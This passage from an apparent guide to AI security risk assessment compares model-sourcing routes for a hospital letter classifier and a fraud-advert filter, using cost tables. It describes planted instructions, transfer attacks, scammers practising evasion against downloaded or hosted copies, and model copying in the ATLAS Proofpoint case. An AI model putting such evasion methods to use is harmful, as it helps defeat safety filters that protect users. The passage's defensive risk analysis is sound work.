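- The hospital wants the model to do more than choose a label, such as writing summaries or booking appointments. A planted instruction could then do far more damage.
- Patients start sending their own letters through a website, so that anyone can write text for the model to read.
- Family doctors adopt a new referral form, or the letters slowly change in other ways. CoSAI lists gradual change in the inputs, called data drift, as a threat in its own right.
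- A supplier offers proof that it stores nothing, or changes its terms.

The hospital should name someone to watch for each event. It should also keep its comparisons of the rejected options, since the quickest way to reconsider is to change one number and add up the columns again.

### A filter that attackers probe every day

A different attacker can change which route is best. Suppose a website for second-hand goods wants a model to block fraudulent adverts. The adverts are public, so a leak would do little harm. But scammers post every day and can see at once whether an advert has appeared. When they find wording that gets through, they use it in a whole campaign.

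The steps are the same, but successful attacks are now frequent, so the site multiplies the cost of each one by the expected number in a year instead of by a probability. It assumes that scammers try 200 campaigns a year and that each successful one costs £5,000. All the other figures are also assumptions.

| | Hosted | Open-weight, unchanged | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaigns that get through** | 60 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
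| **Cost of those campaigns** | £300,000 | £500,000 | £350,000 | £200,000 |
| **Ordinary mistakes** | £60,000 | £90,000 | £50,000 | £90,000 |
| **All other threats** | £30,000 | £15,000 | £35,000 | £35,000 |
| **Total** | £390,000 | £605,000 | £435,000 | **£325,000** |

The scammers' campaigns make training from scratch clearly the best route. Without them, it would be the worst, at £125,000, and fine-tuning would be the best, at £85,000.

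This is because the choice of model determines where scammers can practise. If the site uses an open-weight model unchanged, they can download it and test adverts against it in private until one passes. If the site has fine-tuned the model, they can use the parent model to prepare a transfer attack. They can't download a hosted model, but they can open their own account with the same supplier and practise there, where the site can't see them. To test a model trained from scratch, they have to post on the site, which can log and limit their attempts.

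Such a filter can still be copied. In one ATLAS case study, researchers trained a copy of the filter used by Proofpoint, an email security product, and used what they learned to get past the original. NCSC cites the case as an example of an attack that used publicly available information. The site should therefore show only whether it has accepted an advert, without a score.

The assumed advantage also depends on the site having many labelled adverts. The small image models that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch lost most of their robustness when they had little training data. A filter that a new site trained from scratch on 2,000 adverts could be as easy to fool as a fine-tuned one, and less accurate.

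The number of campaigns determines which route is best. Let N be the number that scammers try each year. In thousands of pounds, the expected losses are

- hosted: 90 + 1.5N
- open-weight, unchanged: 105 + 2.5N
- fine-tuned: 85 + 1.75N
- from scratch: 125 + N

Fine-tuning is cheapest below 20 campaigns a year, the hosted model between 20 and 70, and training from scratch above 70. The site's operators can therefore choose training from scratch without knowing whether they will face 150 campaigns or 300, as long as they are confident that there will be many more than 70.

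Better defences could shift these boundaries. With 200 campaigns, the fine-tuned filter would match the one trained from scratch if the site cut the share that gets through from 35% to 24%, for example by training the filter on disguised adverts. The site can test whether it can reach 24% before it decides.

### How far to trust the totals

The probabilities are guesses, and better records would only partly solve this. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a study that combined ATLAS with incident reports and other sources, points out that the databases share no standard measure of severity. Incident counts also leave out attacks nobody noticed, a particular problem for backdoors.

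Some methods replace each guess with a range. Von der Assen and colleagues did this for a law firm considering a language model to draft letters. The firm estimated, for instance, that it would lose customers zero to five times over ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. A tool then ran 100,000 simulations and gave an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic total.

A range shows uncertainty better than a single figure, but a simulation can make weak estimates look more solid than they are, and it is harder to check than simple sums like the hospital's. The middle total for lost customers was about 1.82 million francs. Under the kind of distribution the tool uses, the average loss would be roughly 250,000 francs, so even five losses would total only about 1.25 million. The published total is therefore hard to reconcile with the firm's own estimates. Von der Assen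 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks.

In the hospital's first table, a 2% chance of losing £4 million counts the same as a certain loss of £80,000, but an organisation might survive the small loss every year and not survive the large one. The team can account for this by estimating the chance of a severe loss separately. On the hospital's assumptions, the chance of at least one loss of £2 million or more over ten years is about 20% with the hosted model and 10% with the unchanged open-weight model. A board could refuse any route above 15%, whatever its average loss. Some harms are also hard to value in money. A hospital that values an injury at £200,000 is making a moral judgement, and it should do so openly instead of leaving the decision to whoever fills in the spreadsheet.

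Choosing a route takes less precision than predicting a loss, which is the best reply to these objections. If every probability in the hospital's first table is twice as high as it should be, the totals are wrong but the routes still rank in the same order. The cost of missed letters does not scale with the probability of attack, but even with that cost included, the fine-tuned model ranks first unless attacks are more than 2.2 times as likely as assumed. It also ranks first at any cost per missed letter above about £90, so two doctors who put that cost at £200 and £2,000 can agree on the route.

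This reply works only for threats that are on the list. No sensitivity test would have revealed the supply-chain risks that all three methods missed in the test by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. Changing one number at a time can also hide the combined effect of several modest errors in the same direction. And a manager who already has a favourite can adjust the guesses until it comes first. To make this harder, two people can fill in the probabilities separately, before anyone adds up the columns, and then discuss the rows where they differ most. If different routes come first in their two tables, the team should spend its time on those rows, or choose between the leading routes on price and accuracy.
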